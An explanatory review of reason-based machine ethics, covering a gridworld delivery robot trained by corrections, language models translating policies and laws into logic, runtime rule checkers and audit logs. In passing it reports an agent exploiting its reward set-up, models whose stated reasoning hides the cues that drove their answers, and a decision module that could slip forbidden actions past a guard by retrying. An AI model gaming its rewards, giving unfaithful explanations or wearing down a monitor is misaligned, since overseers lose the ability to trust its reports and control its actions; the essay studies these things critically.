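The format of the corrections is less neutral. An advisor can name one duty and one reason, and the program turns them into a fixed ranking. Someone who believes that a robot must never push one person into danger to save another can teach it this with a single correction in the bridge dilemma. A utilitarian would want the robot to push the bystander when this would probably save two swimmers, and to wait when there is only one swimmer, who has almost no chance of surviving. If the robot's only labels are "a person is on the bridge" and "a person is drowning", the corrections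 for these two cases contradict each other and cancel both duties, even though the utilitarian has been consistent. The designer can add labels for the number of swimmers and the chance of success, but a utilitarian cares about every difference in degree.

Some moral criticism doesn't fit the format. The advisor speaks only when the agent has violated a duty, so it can't tell the agent that another action would have been more generous than the permissible one it chose. A virtue ethicist who thinks the assistant reported the patient's danger correctly but coldly would have to describe warmth as an action type. The empty starting theory isn't neutral either, because it permits everything until somebody objects. A more cautious designer would forbid any action that could seriously hurt someone until an advisor had approved it.

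## What the prototype agents did in experiments

Dargasz built a working version of this correction method, which Baum and colleagues had only proposed, and tested it in the bridge world. The advisor was a program with its own fixed reason theory: rescue people in the water, don't push anyone off the bridge, and put rescue first if the two conflict. The robot started without rules. Over 100 episodes of correction, it learned both rules and the priority. (An episode is one run of the simulation, which ends when the robot delivers the package or after 100 steps.)

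Before the corrections began, Dargasz trained three neural networks separately. The delivery network trained for 3,000 episodes, with a reward of 1 for each delivery. The rescue network also trained for 3,000 episodes and was rewarded when nobody was left in the water. The bridge-guarding network trained on 30,000 single steps to find the move most likely to push someone into the river. The shield blocks a move if this network rates the move's risk above 0.8.

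Dargasz lists 50 situations in which one move would push someone. The guard rated that move at about 0.98 or higher in 47 of them and between 0.81 and 0.85 in the other three. It rated every other move below 0.07. The guard was therefore accurate in the world it was trained in, though a threshold of 0.85 would have allowed some pushes.

### Rescues and pushes

On the first map, the robot has to cross a bridge that one person is also using. A second person walks along the southern shore towards a spot where they always fall into the water. The table compares the robot's results with those of a single-network agent trained on combined rewards, in 1,000 test episodes on this map and two others.

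| Map | Agent | Deliveries | Episodes with someone in the water | Rescues | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bridge | Reason-based | 1,000 | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| One bridge | Combined rewards | 1,000 | 874 | 874 | 0 |
| Two bridges, dangerous shore | Reason-based | 1,000 | 537 | 536 | 17 |
| Two bridges, dangerous shore | Combined rewards | 1,000 | 877 | 877 | 0 |
| Three bridges, nine by nine tiles | Reason-based | 1,000 | 577 | 568 | 40 |

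A "rescue" here means that the last person left the water, so an episode with two separate accidents can include two rescues. This may be why the robot with the retrained rescue network scored 417 rescues in 396 episodes.

On every map, the reason-based robot pushed people as many times as it detected a conflict between its two duties. It pushed them only when its rules gave priority to a rescue.

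The real difference between the two agents is the 44 pushes. On the first map, the rival rescued 874 people and the reason-based robot 631, but both rescued everyone who fell in while they were still at work. The reason-based robot often delivered its package, which ended the episode, before the second person reached the dangerous spot. The rival had learned where the person would fall, so it went there and waited.

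Those pushes look avoidable. When someone blocked the bridge, the rival agent waited one step for the person to move on and still reached the swimmer in time. The reason-based robot treated the situation as a dilemma only because its rescue network allows one move, the next step on the route it rates as fastest.

### How Dargasz set the rival's ethical weight

The rival was trained on the reward

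R = R_delivery + w (R_push + R_rescue)

where R_push is −1 for each push, R_rescue is 1 for each rescue, and w is the ethical weight. The algorithm by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues looks for the smallest w that always puts the moral rewards first. Let D be a policy's expected delivery reward and M its expected moral reward. The morally best policy beats an alternative if

w > (D_alternative − D_best) / (M_best − M_alternative)

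so w has to exceed this ratio for every morally worse alternative.

Suppose the robot is one step from its goal when someone far away falls in. Delivering now earns 1 and ends the episode. Turning back means completing the rescue on the 10th move and the delivery on the 20th. In Dargasz's training, a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay, so the rescue is worth 0.9⁹w, or about 0.39w, and the later delivery is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. Turning back is better only if 0.39w + 0.14 > 1, which requires a weight above about 2.2. (The distances are invented.)

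The algorithm returned a weight of 0.53 for episodes that begin at the robot's usual starting point and 3.56 over all states. The most demanding state was one in which the robot stood next to its goal and had to turn back. Dargasz trained the rival with a weight of 3.45 and doesn't explain why. If 3.56 is the minimum, 3.45 is too low to guarantee morally optimal behaviour in every state, and in the most demanding one the best policy may be to deliver the package and abandon the swimmer. The rival still made every rescue in the test.

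One possible explanation is that the program couldn't list every state and sampled states instead, so two runs could have found different minimum weights. If so, the reliability of even the 3.56 figure depends on the sample.

The moral rewards also explain why the rival waited at the bridge. When the swimmer is six moves away, the rescue is worth 0.59 (0.9⁵) if the robot sets off at once and 0.53 if it waits one step. Waiting therefore reduces the reward by 0.06, much less than the 1 lost for a push.

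However, the penalty for a push and the reward for a rescue are both 1, and later rewards are discounted, so the penalty for pushing someone now outweighs the reward for a later rescue. An agent that maximises these moral rewards would therefore let a swimmer drown if it could only reach them by pushing someone. This reverses the advisor's priority, although no rule tells the agent to do so. The rival also has no incentive to prevent accidents, because if it could put up a fence at the dangerous spot, it would lose the reward for the rescue.

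### Whether the rival learned the wrong lesson

Dargasz replies that the rival did better by exploiting details of one simulated world. In that world, a swimmer always has 15 steps before drowning, and the second person always falls in at the same place. The robot's observations don't include the time left, but the rival could learn from experience that a short wait did no harm. The advisor knew neither the drowning time nor the chance that a collision would push someone in, so its priority for rescue couldn't depend on them. Dargasz considers this independence an advantage for a robot that will have to work elsewhere.

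The reply is convincing about the dangerous spot, because a delivery robot that stands at one point on the shore waiting for an accident is useless in a town where people fall in elsewhere. It is less convincing about the bridge. Most people would let someone pass before hurrying on if they thought the swimmer could hold out for a moment, and a robot that can't consider this has lost a useful ability.

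Training the rival in many worlds with different drowning times might have taught it when waiting is safe. Dargasz acknowledges this, but the method for calculating the ethical weight requires each action to have exactly one outcome, so a fair test would need a different method. The reason-based robot also used convolutional neural networks, which suit maps and images, while the rival used a plain feedforward network. Some of the difference between the two agents may therefore come from their networks rather than from the use of reasons.

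Knoks and Slavkovik list two weaknesses of agents that learn morality from human training or feedback: their moral behaviour doesn't carry over to new environments, and they can justify a decision only by saying that it maximised the reward. The reason-based robot can justify its decisions better, since it can show the fact, the rule and the priority behind each duty. Its results in new environments were mixed. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot, the robot's rules still applied, but its rescues fell sharply, as did the rival's.

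### Random drownings and collisions

Dargasz next made the outcomes uncertain without retraining the reason-based robot. A collision now pushed the other person into the water with probability 0.5, and at each step a swimmer drowned with a fixed probability. Each test ran 1,000 episodes, all starting in the dilemma.

| Chance of drowning per step | Rescues | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 761 | 456 |
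| 0.11 | 719 | 458 |
| 0.30 | 413 | 450 |

The robot always delivered the package and always put the rescue first. The rescue rates are consistent with the swimmer being two or three steps away. With a drowning chance of 0.1 per step, 81% of swimmers survive two steps and 73% survive three. With a chance of 0.3, the figures are 49% and 34%.

According to the main text of the thesis, only the randomness changed in these tests, but the appendix lists a larger map with three bridges. The appendix is probably wrong, because the robot was using networks trained on the smaller map.

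Dargasz presents the results as evidence of moral robustness, which she defines as changing one's behaviour in proportion to morally significant changes in the situation. An agent trained on rewards might switch from rescuing to waiting when the drowning risk rises from 0.10 to 0.11, because its reward function happens to put the threshold there. The reason-based robot can't do this. But her definition also requires behaviour to change when the situation changes significantly, and the robot behaves the same way at 0.30 and would still push someone off the bridge even if the swimmer had almost no chance.

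A rough calculation shows the harm the fixed priority may have caused, assuming the bridge would have cleared after one step, as it did for the rival. At a drowning risk of 0.1, waiting would have lost about 76 rescues, a tenth of the total, and avoided about 456 pushes. At 0.3, it would have lost about 124 rescues and avoided 450 pushes. Many people would choose to wait in both cases, especially as anyone pushed into the river might drown too. The robot can't make this comparison because its rules include neither probability.

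Dargasz argues that counting rescues is the wrong way to judge an agent that acts on reasons. Given what the advisor knew, putting rescue first was justified, and a higher drowning risk doesn't make the robot less ethical. She suggests that human observers judge the robot's decisions together with its displayed reasoning, which would reveal bad rules that checking only for obedience would miss. But the observers would also need the rescue counts, and Dargasz accepts that bad outcomes should lead an advisor to reconsider.

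### When the networks and the rules disagree

In another test, a person always stood on the left of two bridges. Dargasz first trained the delivery network without the shield, and it learned to take the left bridge because that was the shortest route. When she switched the shield on, the robot kept trying to step onto that bridge and the shield kept stopping it. In 1,000 episodes, the robot pushed nobody and made no deliveries. After she retrained the delivery network with the shield on, the robot used the right bridge and delivered every time, again without pushing anyone.

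Training networks for particular duties also creates a timing problem. In the prototype, Dargasz knew in advance which duties the advisor would teach, so she could train the rescue and guarding networks before the robot had learned either rule. A robot that learned an unexpected duty from a real advisor would have no network that could carry it out. Dargasz proposes that a future system create and train the necessary network when the correction arrives.

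The networks also applied the duties differently from the advisor. Under the advisor's interpretation, the duty not to push anyone required the robot to stay off the bridge while someone else was on it, and to stop if it was already there. The guarding network learned only to avoid the step that would cause a collision, so the robot walked onto occupied bridges and came close to people. The advisor's version of the rescue duty required the robot to go first to whoever had fallen in earliest, but the rescue network sent it to the nearest person. Once, the robot pushed someone off the bridge on its way to someone already in the water, then stopped to rescue the person it had pushed.

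The advisor objected in these cases, but the program ignored the objections because the duty and reason given were already in the robot's reason theory. The correction method can teach the robot that it ought to rescue people, but not what counts as a rescue. The network learns that from the reward function, which Dargasz wrote by hand.

A reward for each person rescued would have encouraged the network to push people into the water and pull them out again, so Dargasz rewarded it only for emptying the water. But this reward ignores who fell in first, which is why the network disagreed with the advisor. Dargasz suggests learning the reward from the advisor's feedback, or deriving it from a formula in temporal logic, which describes sequences of events. Feedback would bring the network closer to the advisor's idea of a rescue, while a formula might let it find a better strategy than the advisor's.

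### When duty always comes before the package

Both agents put moral duties strictly before the delivery, and Dargasz built a map to test whether this is always sensible. On the map, someone is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The robot can take the shortest route to them, or a slightly longer one that passes the delivery point. Both agents took the shortest route. The reason-based robot did so because its rescue network takes full control and has no information about the package. The rival's ethical weight guaranteed the same result.

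Dargasz thinks the detour would probably be acceptable because the robot's main job is to deliver packages. The advisor could in principle teach this if the reason theory also contained practical reasons, such as a package being due, and ranked them against moral ones, but the prototype has no such rules.

On this map, the rival also walked around the delivery point when it started next to it, to avoid delivering the package. In training, a delivery ended the episode, so the robot could no longer earn a reward for the rescue. A real robot would keep working after a delivery, so this behavior is better evidence about the training set-up than about combined rewards. The reason-based robot avoided the problem because its rescue network had trained in episodes that ended only when no one was left in the water.

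The same strictness applies between the two moral duties, and Dargasz considers several ways to relax it. One is to treat a rescue as good enough if its expected reward exceeds a threshold. The robot could then wait for the bridge to clear and still count as fulfilling its duty to rescue. But an observer would see the robot standing still while its display indicated that it was rescuing someone, and could not see the threshold that explained this.

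Another proposal expresses the threshold as a readable rule. If the robot has a move that pushes nobody and still leaves a good enough chance of rescue, it prioritizes not pushing; otherwise, it prioritizes rescue. Suppose the threshold is 50%. In the random tests, waiting one step would leave a chance of about 68% at the lower drowning risk, so the robot would wait. At a risk of 0.3, the chance would be about 29%, so it would risk a push. But it would also risk a push when the swimmer is almost certain to drown whatever the robot does, which endangers the person on the bridge with almost no benefit to the swimmer. A better rule would compare the chance of rescue with and without the push.

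A third proposal needs no such threshold in the rules. It splits the duty to rescue into a duty to get people out before they drown and a duty to get them out as quickly as possible. The first ranks above the duty not to push, and the second ranks below it. If there is time, the robot waits for the bridge to clear and then hurries; otherwise, it pushes. The robot would have to estimate how long the swimmer has left, which its observations don't include, but the rules would at least make clear what the estimate is for.

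### A larger map

The largest test used a nine-by-nine map with three bridges and four moving people, who drowned if left in the water for 20 steps. The guarding network needed 100,000 training steps, compared with 30,000 on the first map, and the other two networks needed 5,000 episodes each. The robot still delivered every package. It made 568 rescues in 577 episodes with someone in the water, although Dargasz also reports that 602 people fell in. Both figures exceed the number of rescues, so some people probably drowned.

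This test has no rival because Dargasz stopped the calculation of its ethical weight after two hours, before it had finished. Failing to finish on a map only slightly larger than the others is a real weakness of the rival's method. Combined rewards might still work on larger maps if an engineer chose the weight by trial and error and gave up the guarantee.

The effort of calculating the weight matters more when the environment keeps changing. After Dargasz moved the person from the left bridge to the right one, the required weight rose from 1.95 to 2.49, and the rival agent needed another 30,000 episodes of training before it delivered every package without pushing anyone. After the same change, the reason-based robot needed its two new networks but no such calculation.

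### From the grid to the world

All these results come from tiny worlds with two moral duties. The simulator gave the robot the morally relevant facts, so the tests don't cover errors in perception. People followed fixed routes and didn't react to the robot. The guarding network relies on the assumption that at most one move in any situation could push someone, which is false when the robot stands on a bridge between two people. Dargasz reports one trained agent per setting, so it is unclear how much the numbers would vary between training runs of the same design.

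No human has yet acted as the advisor in a published test. A program filled this role instead, monitoring every step without fatigue. It applied the same rules to every case, although learning from corrections was meant to avoid writing the rules in advance. The GRACE paper by Jahn and colleagues adds no new measurements.

The closest comparable work from 2026 is the Pinocchio thesis by Alcaraz. Its tests also use small artificial worlds, in which a taxi must obey norms such as a ban on speeding. Unlike Dargasz's tests, they check for norm avoidance, in which an agent brings about an exception to escape a norm. Alcaraz varied whether the agent or an outside event created the exception, whether the agent could reach its goal without one, and whether a second goal gave it an independent reason to enter the state that created the exception. The second goal matters because an ambulance that turns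 on its siren to reach a patient shouldn't be treated like one that does so to avoid the speed limit.

Dargasz's delivery network had little incentive to learn such tricks, because it was trained separately, without any signal that rescues delay deliveries. She plans to train all the networks together, which would remove that protection.

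## Combining language models with symbolic norms

Dargasz's robot got its facts from a simulator and its corrections from a program. A system that serves the public instead receives emails and chat messages, and its norms are in policies and laws written for people. A symbolic reasoner can't use this text until something translates it into symbolic form, and a language model is the obvious tool for this.

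A language model in such a system can extract facts from a message, draft formal rules from a written policy, or be the agent that the rules govern.

### One email through three jobs

Suppose a hospital's assistant receives this email: "This is Tom. My mum had a biopsy on Monday. She's fine with me seeing the results, so could you send them over?" The relevant sentence in the hospital's policy is "Staff may share test results with a relative only if the patient has agreed."

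The fact extractor has to list who is asking, what they want, and how they are related to the patient. Consent is the difficult part, because the email proves only that Tom claims his mother has agreed. If the model records "the patient has agreed", the reasoner will treat this as fact and release the results to anyone who types the same sentence. The model should record a claim by Tom, and the system should then look for the mother's consent in her file.

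The rule drafter has to translate the policy. A correct version is a prohibition:

not agreed → do not share

A model that confuses "only if" with "if" writes this instead:

agreed → share

Both rules are well formed, but the second forbids nothing, so in a system that permits anything the rules don't forbid, the assistant may send the results without consent. The second rule also requires the assistant to send them whenever the patient has agreed, although the policy only permits it.

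Suppose the facts and the rule are both right, and the model answers Tom itself, writing, "I can't share the results, but the oncology team will call your mum tomorrow." The reply passes a check on attachments because it has none, but Tom can guess from it that his mother has cancer.

GRACE's Guard can easily check a phone number, but it has to interpret a sentence to judge whether it hints at a diagnosis. Jahn and colleagues allow the Guard to use neural components for this and accept that some checks can only be probabilistic. They also mention that the Moral Module could hide sensitive details from the agent. If the assistant doesn't know which team is treating the patient, it can't reveal this to Tom.

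Jahn and colleagues cite Dargasz's "guardiance" program as a sign that GRACE is feasible for language models, but they report no measurements from it. The evidence on how well models perform these tasks therefore comes from other systems.

### From written rules to code

*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) defines autoformalization as automatically generating formal statements that capture the meaning of natural-language sentences. Lawyers and programmers used to write such statements by hand. In 1986, for example, Sergot and colleagues published the British Nationality Act as a logic program.

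Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had language models translate US tax forms and their instructions into code. The model writes one small function for each cell that the taxpayer doesn't fill in. The system then runs the code on sample returns for which the correct value of every cell is known. When a cell is wrong, the model rewrites only that cell's function, and the system runs the code again. The final test uses returns that accountants wrote and that weren't used in the repairs.

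Han and colleagues compared this cell-by-cell repair with simpler methods. The table shows the percentage of returns for the 2025 tax year that each model got entirely right.

| Model | Answers directly | Answers with web search | Writes code once | Revises the whole program | Repairs cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38 | 66 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 64 | 52.5 | 95 | 85 |
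| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 | 48 | 55 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | not reported | 62.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | not reported | not reported | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test set has 51 returns, but judging by the percentages, the direct answers were probably scored on 50 returns and the code on 40. The comparison is therefore rough, but the gap is too large for this to explain. Translating the rules into code and running it works far better than asking the same model for the answer, provided the model is strong and can test its code. Given the test results, both Claude models did better when they revised the whole program than when they repaired it cell by cell.

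One wrong rule can make many decisions wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's first draft got 89.3% of the cells right but only 52.5% of the tax returns. On the 2024 forms, the older GPT-5.5 got 91.4% of cells right after repairs but only 35.3% of returns, mainly because it mistranslated the line that computes the refund. A faulty definition of consent in a hospital's rules could cause similar errors, because many other rules depend on it.

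A perfect score also doesn't prove that the code is right, because the test returns cover only about 73% of the code's "if this, then that" branches. Han and colleagues therefore took 50 cells written by Claude Opus 5.5 and had a coding agent either prove that each matched the reference code for every input or find an input on which they differed. It proved 43 equivalent. Of the other seven, six contained errors by the model. The seventh exposed an error in the reference code, which used $400,000 for some widowed taxpayers where the instructions say $200,000. This is a strong argument for formal rules, since nobody can search a paragraph of English for counterexamples in this way.

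Han and colleagues chose tax forms because they are unusually easy to formalise. The researchers describe law as a series of refinements, from constitutions, which have the most authority and the least detail, through statutes and regulations to forms. A duty to respect patients is much closer in detail to a constitution than to a form. Tax researchers also have example returns with the intermediate values filled in. A hospital would have to write its own examples, with the right facts and duties for each, before it could repair its rules in this way.

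### Checking a translation without worked cases

Translating back and forth between English and logic can check a formalization without worked cases. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applies this to traffic and wildlife law. A model turns a legal sentence into logic, turns the logic back into English, and turns that English into logic again. If the two formulas aren't equivalent, the method identifies which step failed and repairs it.

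This check catches careless or unstable translations, but it can miss a consistent misreading. If the model translates the hospital's policy as "agreed → share", the English version becomes "If the patient has agreed, staff must share the results", which translates back into the same formula. A person who compared that sentence with the original policy would see the mistake.

Using another language model as the judge is also risky. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reran a published test of mathematical translations in which a language model graded the results. The grader marked 97% of the translations as correct, but people who checked them found that only 67% were correct. Today's models may be better graders, but a hospital would need to test one on its own policies before relying on it.

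Translation into logic also requires people or models to supply what a text leaves unsaid. The system in *Know Your Limits* (2026) prompts the model to write out the assumptions behind a legal contract, because a solver can use only what is stated. In Tom's case, the policy covers "test results" and the email mentions a biopsy. Unless the translation states that a biopsy is a test, the prohibition doesn't apply and the results go out. But a model that may add whatever seems obvious may also add things the text doesn't support. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* lists this as a known fault in formalised law.

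Some of these additions raise legal questions as much as technical ones. A solver can't settle whether a patient who nods has "agreed", and a formula can pass every technical check while resting on a reading of the law that no court would accept. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026), which adds human checks to the translation of Europe's data protection law, criticizes researchers for treating verification mainly as a technical problem.

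### Drafting rules from safety principles

An engineer may have only a general goal, with no policy to translate. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) starts from goals for a self-driving car, such as merging into heavy traffic. A language model lists the conditions for reaching the goal, merges duplicates, and translates each condition into logic. It also judges which conditions are necessary and which combinations are sufficient. A second stage is meant to check the rules for syntax errors, contradictions and breaches of safety requirements before the car uses them.

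The model works from fixed lists of legal and physical principles. The legal ones come from an existing formalisation of German traffic law, but Rehan and colleagues used ChatGPT to extend both lists, so the rules also rest partly on a language model's output.

They tried the drafting stage on two scenarios with GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date. They report no accuracy figures, but they print some of the results, and these show how errors arise. One condition for merging was "Sufficient distance from other vehicles to merge safely". The model translated it as:

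traffic is not dense → there is a safe distance in front and behind

The translation turns a requirement that the car must meet into a prediction about the road. The prediction is false, since a single car can be right behind you on an otherwise empty road. It is also useless for this goal, because its premise is never true in heavy traffic. Rehan and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the meaning intact, but this example contradicts that. A syntax check would accept the translated rule, and a consistency check probably would too.

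The model also made mistakes when judging necessity and sufficiency in plain language. When asked about each condition separately, it classified a safe distance as unnecessary for merging, but it contradicted this by answering no when asked whether the car could merge without one. In the second scenario, keeping a constant speed on a motorway, one set of conditions the model judged sufficient was driver control, a legal speed, good tyre grip and no sudden changes in traffic, even though all of these can hold when there is an obstacle on the road.

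Stronger models would probably avoid these particular mistakes, but people would still need to decide what counts as merging successfully, because a solver can only test rules against requirements that someone has already written down.

### Delphi and its hybrid

Delphi uses a neural network for more of the task than any of these systems do. The network produces a moral verdict directly from a description of a situation, without using stored reasons. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built from an 11-billion-parameter language model that had additional training in common sense. This model was then trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly by educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

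Delphi is sensitive to context. It accepts killing a bear to save a child but rejects killing one to please a child. On examples it hadn't seen, its verdicts matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. The comparison favours Delphi because its training data and the test examples came from the same collection.

Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts how visitors to Delphi's website soon found it easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and how a disclaimer appeared within days. Delphi also labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful.

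Jiang and colleagues measured the bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the 8,094 statements. The average was about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the sentences used "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the rejections may therefore have described how the world treats people, but this can't be confirmed because Delphi doesn't give its reasons. Further training on 78,131 queries from the website, with answers that people had checked, lowered the overall rate from 1.3% to 0.7% for the original wording and from 0.2% to 0.1% for the "should" wording.

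The researchers also built a hybrid that adds written rules to Delphi. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it produces rewordings and splits the sentence into parts such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child". Delphi judges each rewording and part. A second model lists likely implications of the event, and the program counts morally important terms in them to apply ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The hybrid then builds a graph with a node for each judgement and an edge for each logical conflict between two judgements.

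A solver then decides which judgements to keep by maximising

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if judgement i stays and 0 if the solver drops it. The weight wᵢ is 3 for Delphi's verdicts on the original sentence and its rewordings, and 1 for Delphi's verdicts on the parts and for judgements from written rules. For each conflicting pair, xᵢⱼ adds a point unless both judgements stay. The final verdict is a majority vote among the judgements that remain.

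These weights give the rules little influence. Suppose Delphi approves of an act in the original sentence and in two rewordings, but the rule "do not kill" condemns it. Keeping all four judgements scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 10. Dropping the rule scores 9 for the remaining judgements plus 3 for the resolved conflicts, a total of 12. Dropping Delphi's three judgements scores only 4, so the solver discards the rule. It would take ten rule-based judgements against the act to outweigh Delphi's three. In GRACE, by contrast, a single undefeated prohibition rules an action out.

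The hybrid works best when Delphi's judgements contradict each other. For example, Delphi rated "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral but rated two rewordings of it as negative, and the hybrid's final verdict was negative. The hybrid improved accuracy by 3.7% on a set of morally charged queries that were difficult for Delphi, but reduced it by 2.0% on ordinary examples. The graph lets a person see which judgement came from which rule and change the rules. But many of the judgements are still Delphi's own (five of the eleven in the genocide example), and a reader can't find out why Delphi made them.

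### Checking an agent's actions against rules

Rules can govern a language model more strictly if a separate program tests each action before it happens. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger (such as an attempt to run a command), a condition to test, and a response (such as blocking the command or asking the user). In tests, handwritten rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by coding agents and all hazardous actions by embodied agents. The checks added only milliseconds of delay.

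Rules drafted by OpenAI's 2024 model o1 did less well. In the tests with embodied agents, they caught about 71% of the hazards, and about 4.5% of the actions they flagged were harmless. The missed hazards are more worrying than the false alarms, because a user can overrule a needless warning but gets no warning of a missed hazard.

The length of the delay depends on the kind of action. A program can inspect a command such as "delete this folder" almost instantly. To check the reply to Tom for hints about a diagnosis, the system probably has to call a language model again. Suppose extracting the facts, writing the reply and checking it each take two seconds. The reply then takes six seconds, and every rejected draft adds four more. A delay this long is acceptable for email but awkward in a spoken conversation.

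Wrong facts also cause wrong refusals. If the extractor overlooks 5% of the consents in patients' files, the assistant turns away 5% of the relatives who are entitled to the results, however good its rules are. A designer could have the assistant ask the patient before refusing, which would take time but require no change to the rules.

### Models trained on written principles

The main alternative to encoding norms symbolically is to leave them in plain language and train a model to follow them. In Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it using a written principle, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. They then have a model compare pairs of answers using the principles, and use its preferences for further training. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", from 2024, trains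 models to recall the relevant parts of a written safety policy and reason about them before answering.

This approach handles cases for which nobody wrote a rule. Suppose Tom's mother is unconscious and the doctors need him to help decide on her treatment. The rule "not agreed → do not share" forbids telling him anything, and the assistant will follow it until an advisor objects. A model that has read the whole policy may infer that the rule protects patients' control over their information, which Tom's mother can't currently exercise, and refer him to a doctor. It can also detect facts that have no label in the reasoner's list, such as Tom's email coming from an address that is new to the hospital.

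Plain language also doesn't have to be translated into logic, so one mistranslated "only if" can't corrupt every later decision. The model may still misinterpret the sentence, but it interprets it again for each decision, with the rest of the policy and the email as context. And one model can cover a very wide range of topics. Delphi produces moral judgments about situations ranging from mowing the lawn at night to ignoring a call from the boss, and a symbolic system would need facts and rules for each.

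The tax results are the best evidence for a separate formal reasoner. GPT-6 got 38% of returns right when it worked directly from the instructions, and 95% when it turned them into code once and a computer ran the code. But the tax forms contain chains of up to 30 dependent steps, and GPT-5.5's errors were concentrated in the longer chains. The moral rules in GRACE's examples need only one or two steps, which a good language model can handle without a solver. A solver would help more where a hospital's policy, data protection law and a patient's instructions all apply to the same request.

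A formal reasoner also applies a stored rule to Tom just as it would to the next relative, if the facts are the same. A language model that rereads the policy for each request may decide differently because Tom is more polite or writes better English. For a hospital that has to treat people equally, consistency may matter more than a slightly higher rate of good decisions.

Jahn and colleagues object that Constitutional AI relies on opaque neural reasoning and has no transparent way to justify its decisions. Current models write out their reasoning at length, which could address this objection, but only if the text reflects what actually determined the answer.

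Experiments show that the reasons a language model gives for its answer are often not the ones it acted on. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added irrelevant cues to questions, such as a remark that the user thought a certain answer was right. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations justified the wrong answers but almost never mentioned the cue. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These models are old, and the percentages for current ones may be quite different. But a fluent explanation is not in itself evidence that the model acted for the reasons it gives.

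GRACE links reason and decision more firmly, because the rule it displays is the one that removed the option of sharing the results. This link covers only the step from facts to duties. If a language model extracted the facts, it may have recorded the mother's consent because Tom wrote so warmly about her, and the system would then reason validly from a false premise. But the mistake would appear as a single entry, "the patient has agreed", which a nurse can check against the patient's file before anyone sends the results.

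## What can be audited, explained and contested

A reason-based system can store the consent entry that the nurse checked, along with an entry for every later step of the decision. An auditor can then look for the step that went wrong instead of judging only the outcome. How much the auditor can learn from an entry depends on whether a symbolic program or a neural network produced it.

### One decision as a record

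GRACE's modules already exchange most of the information that such a record needs, but Jahn and colleagues don't define a log format. Wickramarachchi and colleagues define one for the facts in their screw-fastening design, where each fact carries its source and confidence. They also want the planner to output each plan with the queries and limits that certify it.

The table applies both ideas to the therapy patient who announces a plan to self-harm in the park and asks the assistant not to intervene. The confidence scores are invented.

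| Entry | Recorded value | What an auditor can verify | What rests on a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | The patient's text and the time | That the stored text matches the original | Nothing |
| Facts | Harm is foreseeable (0.91); patient wants no intervention (0.98); location is sensitive (0.84); threshold 0.50 | That the same classifier gives the same scores again | Whether the facts are true |
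| Triggered rules | Harm → report; wish → follow; sensitive data → protect | That every rule whose premise is on the list of facts appears here | Nothing beyond the facts |
| Priorities used | Reporting and wishes each outrank privacy; neither outranks the other | That the stored reason theory had this order at the time | Nothing |
| Defeated rule | Sensitive data → protect, defeated by reporting | That this follows from the priorities and the conflict | Whether the duties conflict, if a network judged this |
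| Permitted action types | Report the harm; follow the wish | That the rules yield exactly this set | Nothing beyond the entries above |
| Proposed action | Call number N | That the Decision-Making Module proposed it | Why the module preferred calling to following the wish |
| Guard's verdict | Allowed, as "report the harm" | That N is an emergency number | Whether the words spoken on the call amount to a report |

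An auditor can recompute every step from the triggered rules to the permitted action types and should get exactly the same result. This works only if the hospital keeps old versions of the system, because each correction can change the reason theory and each round of training changes the classifier.

The record should also include facts that the system rejected. If "the patient is under 18" scored 0.49, just below the threshold, the rules for minors wouldn't apply, and a reader who saw only the accepted facts wouldn't know how close they came to applying. For value-laden facts such as "harm is foreseeable", the choice of threshold is also a moral judgement that doesn't appear in the rules.

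Rejected actions also matter because the Decision-Making Module can try again after each rejection, so a Guard that makes occasional mistakes may eventually let a forbidden action through. If the Guard wrongly passes 2% of forbidden actions and its errors are independent, a module that proposes 30 forbidden actions in a row has a 45% chance of getting at least one through. If the Guard approved a phone call on the 30th attempt, a log of only the final action would show that call and omit the 29 rejected attempts before it.

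The log is itself sensitive because it contains the patient's location and plan. A hospital could remove the message before sharing the log with outside auditors, but the auditors could then check only the reasoning, not whether the patient was in danger.

### How a decision was made and why it was right

Knoks and Slavkovik quote a survey of AI research that separates explanation from justification. An explanation describes how a system reached its decision, while a justification gives reasons why the decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it.

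"The classifier scored the harm at 0.91, which triggered the reporting rule" is an explanation of the therapy assistant's phone call, while "the patient was in danger" is part of a justification for it. If the patient was only quoting a song, the explanation is still correct, but the justification fails because a normative reason has to be a fact. If the assistant had picked the call at random while the patient really was in danger, someone could still justify the call, even though the danger played no part in the assistant's choice.

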